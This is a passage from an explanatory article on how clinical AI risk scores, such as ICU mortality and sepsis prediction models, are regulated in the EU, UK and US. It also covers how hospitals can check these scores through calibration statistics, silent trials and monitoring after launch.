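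Read literally, Rule 11 assigns class III to a score that might lead a doctor to withdraw life support. The official guidance also considers how strongly the output determines the decision. A score that helps staff set priorities for critically ill patients would probably be in class IIb, though the purpose the company states for it could change this. In either class, an independent assessor called a notified body must examine the product before the company can sell it. Device law requires instructions that describe the product's performance and limitations, but has no specific rule on explaining individual predictions.

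The AI Act adds requirements for high-risk systems. AI that is itself a medical device is in this group if a notified body must assess it, so the imagined score would be high-risk.

Article 13 requires such a system to be transparent enough for the hospital to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state its accuracy and known risks and, "where applicable", describe its technical ability to provide information relevant to explaining its output. This wording suggests that a system without an explanation feature can comply if staff can interpret the score in some other way, and the article doesn't mention feature attributions. A court could still take a stricter view of an opaque model.

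Article 14 requires that the people responsible for human oversight be able to understand the system's limitations, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly and override it. The article mentions the available interpretation tools and methods as something to take into account when interpreting the output. A SHAP display would be one such tool, but the company doesn't have to supply it.

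Article 86 of the Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that significantly affect them, covering the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only to systems on a separate list of sensitive uses in Annex III, which includes systems for triaging emergency patients but not medical devices in general. An intensive care patient's family would therefore have no right under this article to an explanation of a decision based on the imagined score, unless the score also counted as a triage system.

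The same distinction determines when the duties begin. An amending law that came into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products subject to EU product law. Medical devices are in the second group, so Articles 13 and 14 won't apply to the company until August 2028. If it also sold the score for emergency triage, the earlier date would probably apply.

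In December 2025, the European Commission proposed a reform of device law that would move medical devices to another part of the AI Act's list of product laws. Articles 13 and 14 would then no longer apply directly to these devices, though the Commission could introduce similar requirements through device law. The proposal would also rewrite Rule 11. If Parliament and the member states adopt the proposal unchanged before August 2028, the imagined score might never come under the two articles.

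Data protection law may entitle patients to more explanation. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, people can request meaningful information about the logic of a decision made solely by automated means. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that a credit score can be such a decision if a lender relies heavily on it. A mortality score might also qualify if doctors routinely followed it. In 2025, the court held that a complex formula is not an adequate explanation, and suggested telling people how far changes in their data would have changed the result. A company could do this by changing an input and rerunning the model, without calculating any attributions.

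### The United Kingdom

The United Kingdom has no equivalent of the AI Act. Its device regulations date from 2002 and are based on older EU directives. Great Britain still accepts many devices with the EU's CE mark, so a company with European approval could probably sell the score there. Northern Ireland applies EU device law.

The MHRA's published position on explanations is its joint statement with the FDA and Health Canada, *Transparency for machine learning-enabled medical devices*. It contains the same definition, which includes logic only "when available". The statement builds on two earlier principles, that users should receive clear, essential information and that developers should focus on how people and the AI perform together. A company would ideally satisfy the second principle by showing that staff make better decisions with its display, but experiments with attributions have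 mostly not found such an improvement.

### If the company keeps the SHAP chart

A company that shows attributions voluntarily must still meet the general rules. The FDA reminds companies in its clearance letters that labelling must be "truthful and not misleading". A chart that names the wrong measurement could arguably break that rule, at least if the FDA treats the chart as labelling. The company must also assess the risk of misinterpretation, which is relevant because staff may mistake an attribution for treatment advice. In the EU, Article 14 requires that staff be able to interpret the output correctly, and a misleading chart would make that harder.

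None of these rules specifically requires a test of faithfulness. A company could show that nurses read its chart correctly without checking whether the chart describes what the model does.

The lack of a rule requiring attributions is defensible, because a legal duty to display SHAP values would not guarantee that clinicians understand the model. But the present rules may discourage companies from offering explanations, because adding a chart to the score gives them another output to test for misinterpretation.

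### What authorised products disclose

The FDA publishes a summary for each device it clears through 510(k). The EU requires a public summary of safety and clinical performance only for implants and class III devices, so a score in class IIb wouldn't need one. Medical Device Network reports that VUNO, the company behind iMORS, has EU certification for DeepCARS, a tool for predicting patient deterioration used in more than 130 South Korean hospitals. American summaries are the easiest to compare for such products.

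| Product | What it displays | Authorised setting |
|---|---|---|
| CLEWICU | Likelihood of unstable circulation within 8 hours, and whether the patient is at low risk | Adult critical care, US |
| Etiometry Platform | Four indices, such as the risk of inadequate oxygen delivery | Intensive care, US |
| eCARTv5 | Risk of death or transfer to intensive care within 24 hours | Adult wards, US |
| AITRICS-VC | Existing scores such as NEWS | General wards, US |
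| VitalCare | Risk of death within 6 hours, among other predictions | Intensive care and wards, South Korea |

None of the American products in the table is an hourly mortality score for intensive care. CLEWICU is the closest, and the FDA cleared the version described here in January 2024 (FDA, 2024). It predicts unstable circulation that will require a vasopressor or a drug to strengthen the heartbeat, so the outcome it predicts depends partly on doctors' treatment decisions.

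The company had retrained its models on 50 features instead of 80, but the summary doesn't name any of the features or mention attributions. It is fairly detailed about performance. The company tested the models separately on 6,534 stays from the University of Massachusetts and 5,069 from MIMIC-III. The software replayed each stay in order and used only data available up to each moment, so it could not interpolate towards a later laboratory result.

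Sensitivity was 63% in the first dataset and 69% in the second. The positive predictive value was 12% and 10%, so about nine in ten alerts were not followed by the predicted event. These results met the targets, which were a sensitivity of 60% and a positive predictive value of 10%. The second model, which identifies patients at low risk, had a specificity of about 90% in both datasets, so it presumably labelled about one in ten of the patients who did deteriorate as low-risk.

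Both tests used old records, and the MIMIC-III records end in 2012. The summary contains no evidence that patients did better when staff used the software, and the FDA didn't require any for this clearance.

The FDA also approved a plan that lets the company retrain the models for hospitals whose data differ, without making a new submission. Retrained models must meet the same minimum figures on data from at least three sites, with no site contributing more than half of the data. The published criteria don't include a behavioural test, although retraining can change a model's behaviour without changing its accuracy.

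The version of the Etiometry Platform that FDA (2026) cleared in April calculates four indices for problems such as poor oxygen delivery and a build-up of lactate. Three are only for children aged up to 12. The summary warns staff to review the primary data and never base a decision on the indices alone, which are "potentially imperfect" and may contradict each other. These warnings help prevent misuse, but a nurse who sees two indices disagree still has to use the primary data to work out which to trust.

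The ward product, eCARTv5, includes death in its predicted outcome. Its boosted-tree model produces a score from 0 to 100 that is easy to mistake for a percentage risk. According to Innolitics, the company scales the score by specificity, so a 93 means that roughly 93% of the observations without a later deterioration scored lower. The screen also shows the odds of deterioration observed at that score, which are a much better guide to the patient's risk. The software uses only vital signs that a clinician has confirmed, which should keep out some false readings from slipped probes.

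In a prospective test on 205,946 hospital stays, eCARTv5 had an AUROC of 0.828 for death or transfer and 0.913 for death alone. The company also published a model card, *eCARTv5 Clinical Deterioration Suite*, with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), an industry group. According to the card, the product isn't cleared for intensive care. The card lists an AUROC for deterioration of 0.834 in one study, with a confidence interval from 0.834 to 0.835, and 0.895 in another. The interval is narrow because the first study had so many patients, and a new hospital's result could well fall outside it.

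In South Korea, VitalCare predicts death in intensive care. Asia Business Daily's *AITRICS 'VitalCare', New Medical Technology Assessment Postponement Confirmed* reports that AITRICS, which also makes VC-MORS, received approval on the basis of three confirmatory trials. In the United States, FDA (2024) cleared a different product with a similar name, AITRICS-VC, to calculate NEWS and two similar scores by fixed rules and to display patients whose scores exceed a threshold. The FDA required no clinical data, and the clearance summary expressly rules out use in intensive care. An American hospital therefore can't treat the Korean trials as evidence for AITRICS-VC.

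## What can a clinician or a hospital check, and how?

A supplier's figures describe how a model performed on other hospitals' patients. Staff can find out a good deal about how it performs on their own patients, and only a few checks need access to the model's inner workings or the developer's help.

| Who can check | What they can check | Failures this catches | Failures this misses |
|---|---|---|---|
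| Clinician at the bedside | Input values, intended use, agreement with the examination | Slipped probes, old results, unsuitable patients | Wrong output from correct inputs |
| Unit, over months | Calibration, alerts, warning time, results by patient group | Risks that are too high or too low, late or useless alerts | Rare errors, harm hidden by changes in treatment |
| Hospital, before launch | Silent trial, altered records | Faulty data feeds, poor local accuracy, no response to danger signs | How staff will react to the score |
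| Developer, or a tester with access to the model | Faithfulness, training data, changes between versions | Misleading charts, leaked outcomes, unannounced changes | Whether the model works in this hospital |

### At the bedside

The quickest check is whether the score used the right data. A nurse can compare the listed heart rate and oxygen saturation with the monitor and see when the laboratory measured the lactate. Checking all 44 variables every hour would take too long, so it makes sense to start with values that have changed since the last score and laboratory results that are several hours old. Software can list both without an attribution method, so the nurse doesn't have to choose what to check from an attribution chart that may be misleading.

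Clinicians also need to know which patients a model was built for. The iMORS developers excluded everyone with a limit on treatment, for example, so their accuracy figures don't cover such patients. A model's scores may also be unusable at certain times. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in a sepsis model from Epic Systems, an American company that makes hospital record software. Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from a patient's first hour until a blood count is available. At the University of Michigan, 30% of the patients with sepsis met the criteria for it within that hour and had no blood count, so they had no usable score beforehand.

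A score that hospitals use on ordinary wards may also need a different threshold in intensive care. *Prediction of 48-h Intensive Care Unit Mortality in Hospitalized Cancer Patients* applied one such score, the Epic Deterioration Index, to cancer patients in intensive care. The average score was 62.6 for those who died within 48 hours and 53.5 for the others. One American hospital group sends its highest alert at 60. If the scores in each group follow a bell curve, that threshold would flag about 57% of the patients who died within 48 hours and about 35% of the others.

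The third check is to examine the patient before looking at the score. The doctors in the sepsis simulation probably recognised dangerous doses because they had already worked out doses themselves. If the score and the examination disagree, the first step is to recheck the inputs. If the inputs are correct and the patient looks ill, a low score is no reason to wait. If the patient looks well but the score is high, a second examination is worthwhile, because the score is mainly there to help staff find something they have overlooked.

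When staff disagree with the model, a single patient's outcome can't show which was right, because most patients with a predicted risk of 30% survive. But if staff note each serious disagreement when it happens, the unit can later count how often each was right.

### Counting outcomes over months

Suppose a unit wants to know whether a displayed risk of 20% is accurate for its own patients. It collects patients whose predicted risk was about 20% and finds that 28% of them died within the prediction horizon. The model seems to underestimate the risk, but the unit has to allow for chance. With $\hat p$ as the observed death rate among $n$ patients, an approximate 95% confidence interval is

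$$\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p\,(1-\hat p)}{n}}$$

For 100 patients, this gives about 19% to 37%. The interval includes 20%, so the result can't show that the model is miscalibrated. For 400 patients, it gives about 24% to 32%, which excludes 20%, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the difference.

If the observed death rate were 28%, just over 120 patients would be enough for the interval to exclude 20%. But the observed rate varies from sample to sample, so if the true rate is 28%, a unit needs about 210 patients for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. In a unit that admits 1,000 patients a year, perhaps one in ten has a predicted risk near 20% at the chosen time. Collecting 210 such patients would take about two years, and collecting 400 would take about four.

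Counting every hourly prediction to speed this up would make the result look more precise than it is. If the 100 patients each had 48 predictions of about 20%, the unit would have 4,800 predictions, and the formula would give an interval of 27% to 29%. That interval is too narrow, because the unit would still have observed only 28 deaths among 100 patients. The simplest remedy is to use one prediction per patient.

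The rule for choosing that prediction must not depend on what happened to the patient afterwards. It could select the prediction at 8 a.m. on the second day or at a randomly chosen hour, but not the highest prediction of the stay. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, show how much the choice can matter. They studied 31,951 visits to three hospitals near Boston where the second version of Epic's sepsis model was running silently.

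The researchers first used each patient's highest score, taken from the eight hours before sepsis for patients who developed it and from the whole visit for everyone else. This gave an AUROC of 0.86 and a positive predictive value of 14.5%. They then checked at each hour of a visit whether sepsis followed within eight hours. With this method, the average AUROC was 0.62 and the positive predictive value was about 4%, or 24 false alerts for every true one. The hourly figures are closer to what a nurse who receives the alerts would experience.

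A unit can also test calibration across all its patients at once, by fitting a line to predicted and observed risks:

$$\text{log-odds of death} = a + b \times \text{predicted log-odds}$$

For a well-calibrated model, $a$ is 0 and $b$ is 1. If $b$ is below 1, the predictions are too extreme. Estimating $a$ and $b$ needs fewer patient-years than checking one risk level, because every patient contributes, but it can miss an error confined to a narrow range of risk. The estimates can also be used to correct the predictions. If $b$ is 1 and $a$ is 0.44, a displayed 20% should be 28%, and a displayed 5% should be 7.6%.

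A hospital can assess alerts in less time than calibration. If 200 patients had at least one alert and 30 of them died within the prediction horizon after their first alert, the positive predictive value is 15%, with a confidence interval of roughly 10% to 20%. That is precise enough for staff to decide whether the alerts are worth answering.

Warning time is harder to measure, because it should end when staff act, not when the event occurs. Wong and colleagues measured it this way for sepsis, taking the first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture as the sign that clinicians had recognised the problem. Counting only scores from before that order lowered the AUROC by just 0.01 to 0.03. Among patients the model flagged before staff acted, the median warning time ranged from 1.4 to 7.1 hours across four health systems.

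The true margin is probably smaller, since a nurse may call a doctor well before anyone enters an order. Staff could also see the alerts, so an alert could prompt cultures and antibiotics, which are part of the study's definition of sepsis, and thus help make itself count as correct. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that sepsis rates didn't change after the new model was introduced. For a mortality score, the first vasopressor could serve as the sign of recognition.

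Finally, the unit should repeat its counts for different groups of patients. In Tuttle's per-patient analysis, the AUROC was 0.75 for patients over 69, compared with 0.86 overall. Among patients who didn't develop sepsis, the model raised an alert for 32% of those over 69, compared with 12% overall. Results for small groups should be read with caution. The model caught 35% of sepsis cases among patients under 34, but there were only 54 such cases, and the interval runs from about 22% to 48%.

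### A sepsis model that did worse than its maker reported

Epic's first sepsis model shows why hospitals should check a model's performance themselves. Epic released it in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. According to *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, Epic reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83 from studies at three sites.

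In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a test of Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays and found an AUROC of 0.63. At the alert threshold they examined, the model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, although it raised alerts in 18% of all stays. Other hospitals also found lower figures than Epic reported. The meta-analysis of three studies found a combined AUROC of 0.65, and chance could explain almost none of the large differences between hospitals.

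One likely reason is that the model used antibiotic orders as an input, so the score partly reflected what the doctor already suspected. Wong's 2026 paper also lists the developer's choice of outcome, which didn't follow a clinical definition of sepsis.

Epic brought out a second version in 2022. It uses boosted trees, and each hospital can adjust it to its own past patients. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters, starting right after each health system had switched to it. They set the threshold at each site so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases:

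| Health system | AUROC | Score needed for an alert | PPV per encounter | PPV per prediction, within 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 3% |
| Oregon | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 4% |
| Emory (Atlanta) | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 5% |
| MetroHealth (Cleveland) | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 5% |

Epic had told the researchers to expect 0.83 to 0.86, so this time the local results broadly confirmed the supplier's figures. But the thresholds differed widely. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught far fewer than 60% of its cases.

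Wong's AUROCs also fell when every prediction counted separately, but only to between 0.75 and 0.85 for a 12-hour horizon, compared with Tuttle's 0.62. The gap may be partly because the Boston hospitals ran the model without local adjustment. It is probably also because Tuttle and colleagues calculated a separate AUROC for each hour since admission and averaged the results. Most sepsis occurs soon after arrival, so a model that gives new arrivals higher scores has an advantage when an evaluation pools all hours, and calculating each hour separately removes it. Before comparing two suppliers' AUROCs, a hospital therefore has to ask how each one was calculated.

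Tuttle and colleagues also tested muting further alerts for eight hours after the first, a common remedy for too many alerts. The AUROC dropped to 0.53, barely better than chance. They suspect that early false alerts silenced later true ones. The drop may overstate the harm, because a muted hour presumably counted as a miss even when the first alert was correct and staff were already treating the patient.

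By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, according to Epic. More than 100 organisations were still using the original, four years after the Michigan study.

### Before launch

In a silent trial, a hospital does this counting on live patients before staff see the score. As in a test on old records, the predictions can't affect outcomes because clinicians can't act on them, but the data arrive as they would in real use. For example, a research database may list a lactate result under the time of the blood test, but a live system receives it only when the laboratory releases it.

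*The silent trial* reports that a model for detecting blocked kidneys in infants had an AUROC of 0.90 during development but 0.50, no better than guessing, in its first silent trial on live data. The infants' ages, the balance of left and right kidneys and the image format had all changed. After the researchers corrected for these changes, the model reached 0.85 to 0.91 in two further silent datasets. A change of laboratory units or a new type of monitor could reduce a mortality model's accuracy in a similar way.

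*Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation*, a cardiology review, lists what to measure in a silent trial, including calibration, results by patient group, missing data, delays, changes in the patient population and how often the model is run on patients it wasn't built for.

A hospital should base the length of the trial on the number of deaths it needs to observe. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* reports a six-month silent trial on 1,052 admissions at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London. The model predicted length of stay, so every admission provided an outcome to check it against. At 5% mortality, the same trial would have included only about 53 deaths.

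*Predictive model for daily risk alerts in sepsis patients in the ICU* tested a daily mortality model on a sample of roughly that size, but with past records. Of the 417 patients, all at a local hospital, 67 died. The AUROC was 0.73, with an interval of about 0.66 to 0.80 by a standard approximation, so the sample was large enough to distinguish this result from the model's 0.84 on the Boston database. The paper also reports that 81.8% of the local predictions were correct, but predicting survival for everyone would have been correct 83.9% of the time.

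There are no formal guidelines for silent trials yet. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 such trials published between 2015 and 2025. Nearly all reported technical measures such as the AUROC, but far fewer checked the outputs against what clinicians on site found to be true. According to the University of Adelaide's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine*, an international project called CANAIRI is developing guidance. Until it appears, a hospital can at least write down in advance which results would stop the launch, such as a positive predictive value below 10%, so that a disappointing figure is harder to explain away afterwards.

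Few patients in a silent trial will have a rare and dangerous combination of values, so the hospital should also test altered records, as the Virginia Tech researchers did. This requires a test system that accepts invented patients, but not access to the model's code. The unit's doctors could write perhaps 30 cases and state for each whether the risk should rise, fall or stay the same. A model that ignores very slow breathing would fail this test within minutes. The cases can't show how accurate the model is on real patients or reveal a fault that nobody thought to test for, but the hospital can run them again after every update.

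### Did the score help, or the team that answered it?

A hospital may also want to know whether patients do better once staff can see a score. Several studies have examined this for the Epic Deterioration Index, a score from 0 to 100 that is meant to identify hospital patients who are getting worse. All of them studied the whole response to the score.

RWJBarnabas Health, a hospital group in New Jersey, first checked the index locally. Becker's Hospital Review reports that a committee used the validation phase to check how often the alerts fired and whether they fired for the right patients. The committee found the index too sensitive and settled on three alert levels, with red alerts starting at a score of 60. The group also chose to send alerts to the rapid response team, specialists who come to the bedside when a patient deteriorates, rather than to the patient's own nurse or doctor.

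An evaluation in 11 of the group's hospitals, published in *NEJM AI* in 2026, reported lower mortality after the rollout. One of the study's senior authors attributes the benefit to "the partnership around the algorithm". RWJBarnabas Health credits a combination of staff education, greater awareness, alerts in the record and automatic calls to the rapid response team.

A before-and-after comparison can show that deaths fell when the hospitals introduced the whole package, but not how much each part contributed or whether the same team would have done as well with a different score. The Deterioration Index isn't especially accurate. When Edelson, Churpek and colleagues (2024) compared six warning scores on ward patients in seven Yale hospitals, it had an AUROC of 0.808 and the lowest positive predictive value of the six.

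Other changes between the two periods could also lower the death rate. For example, RWJBarnabas was still moving its hospitals to Epic's record system while it was preparing to use the index. The death rate among high-risk patients can also fall because the group has changed. Suppose 1,000 patients reached the high-risk level before the rollout and 200 of them died. Staff who know about the index may take vital signs more often, and every extra reading gives a patient another chance to cross the threshold. If 500 less sick patients joined the group this way and 5% of them died, the group's death rate would fall from 20% to 15% even though no lives were saved. To rule this out, an evaluation has to report, for each period, how many patients were high-risk and how many of all patients died.

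*Real-world impact of a sepsis early detection model integrated into clinical workflow* uses a more careful version of the design. The researchers trained models on patients from before the launch to estimate what would have happened to later patients without the alerts. This adjusts for differences between patients, but not for changes in care unrelated to the alerts. Seasonal differences could also affect the comparison, because the earlier period lasted more than a year and the later one only from late August to December.

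*Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (2024) avoids most of these problems by comparing patients who scored just above and just below the alert threshold. These patients are about equally sick, so a sudden difference in outcomes at the threshold probably comes from the alert and the staff's response. The study included 9,938 patients in four medical units of an academic hospital. Alerts were associated with a drop of 10.4 percentage points in the combined rate of emergency team calls, transfers to intensive care and cardiac arrests.

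This is good evidence for the combined effect of the alert and the response, at least for patients near the threshold. But staff decide on calls and transfers. Because the alert brought the nurse and the doctor together to discuss the patient, it could have replaced some emergency calls without making anyone healthier.

A randomised trial gives stronger evidence, and one found fewer deaths with a warning system. NEJM Journal Watch summarises the trial, which randomly assigned 74 hospital units to use the system or not. The system's algorithm used nurses' real-time documentation, much like the Saudi-led model that includes the pattern of monitoring. Across about 60,000 admissions, 0.55% of patients died in the units with the system and 0.95% in the others, or one fewer death for every 250 patients. Most results are weaker. *Efficiency of Early Warning Scores in Adult Emergency Department and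 Inpatient Populations*, which covers earlier reviews, describes the evidence for better outcomes as limited and inconsistent.

These results may not apply to an intensive care mortality score. On a ward, an alert can bring experienced help to a patient whom nobody has examined for hours. An intensive care patient already has a nurse close by and a monitor that sounds alarms, so an alert can add less.

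### After launch

A model that passed every test can become inaccurate when the hospital changes a laboratory method, admits different patients or installs an update. Staff who track only deaths will be slow to notice. The 20-bed unit from the earlier examples has about 12 deaths a month, and chance could easily produce anything from 5 to 19, so a monthly comparison of predicted and observed deaths would reveal only a very large error.

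Monitoring a model's inputs and outputs reveals many faults much sooner than counting outcomes does. If the share of patients with a lactate result drops from 80% to 30% overnight, a data feed has probably failed. The average predicted risk and the number of alerts a day are also easy to plot. A sudden jump in either is a reason to investigate, though it could reflect a few very sick admissions. Outcome counts are still necessary, because a model's accuracy can decline slowly while its inputs look normal.

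*Evolution of deep learning for structural magnetic resonance imaging analysis*, a review about brain scans, recommends that hospitals also track failure events and model versions. Someone also needs the authority to switch the model off. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of models in use, found many calls for clear ownership and a way to retire models, but few studies of how organisations arrange either.

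When a hospital gets a new version of a model, it can run the old and new versions side by side. Wong and colleagues compared Epic's two sepsis models this way, with the old one calculating scores in the background. Testing the new version silently first would have been safer, but the hospitals depended on the alerts and couldn't test both models silently. A hospital installing its first mortality score doesn't yet depend on it, so it can test the score silently before using it.

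### What the developer has to show

A hospital can test whether an attribution chart is faithful only if it can run the model on records with inputs removed and get a chart for each patient. The random-weights test requires access to the network itself. Few hospitals have the staff to run these tests, so they could ask the supplier for the results or for permission to have an independent group run them.

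The hospital also needs answers that no test on its own patients would supply:

- Which patients did the developers exclude, and did they remove those with limits on treatment?
- Did they fill gaps with measurements taken after the time of the prediction?
- Do the inputs include orders, drugs or the timing of tests?
- Do the accuracy figures count patients or hours?
- What changed in the latest version, and did the developers repeat the behavioural tests?

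The answers can reveal a fault that would otherwise take months to find, such as accuracy that depends on comfort care. They can't replace a silent trial, because a carefully built model may still perform badly on a new hospital's data. Legal disclosure duties cover only some of these questions, so a hospital would do well to have the contract require answers to the rest, along with advance notice of every update.

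A hospital can ask the supplier for a completed TRIPOD+AI checklist, with a page reference for each item, and see at once if the calibration results are missing. TRIPOD+AI is for studies that develop or test a prediction model, and covers the data source, the choice of patients, missing values, the outcome and the model's performance, including calibration. Wong and colleagues followed it in their 2026 study. DECIDE-AI applies to the first small studies in which clinicians use a system on real patients, and covers safety and human factors such as how often staff override the output.

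Both are reporting standards, so a poor model can meet them if the supplier describes its results honestly. Tuttle's 0.86 and 0.62 come from the same model and patients, and a study could report either one and still complete the checklist.
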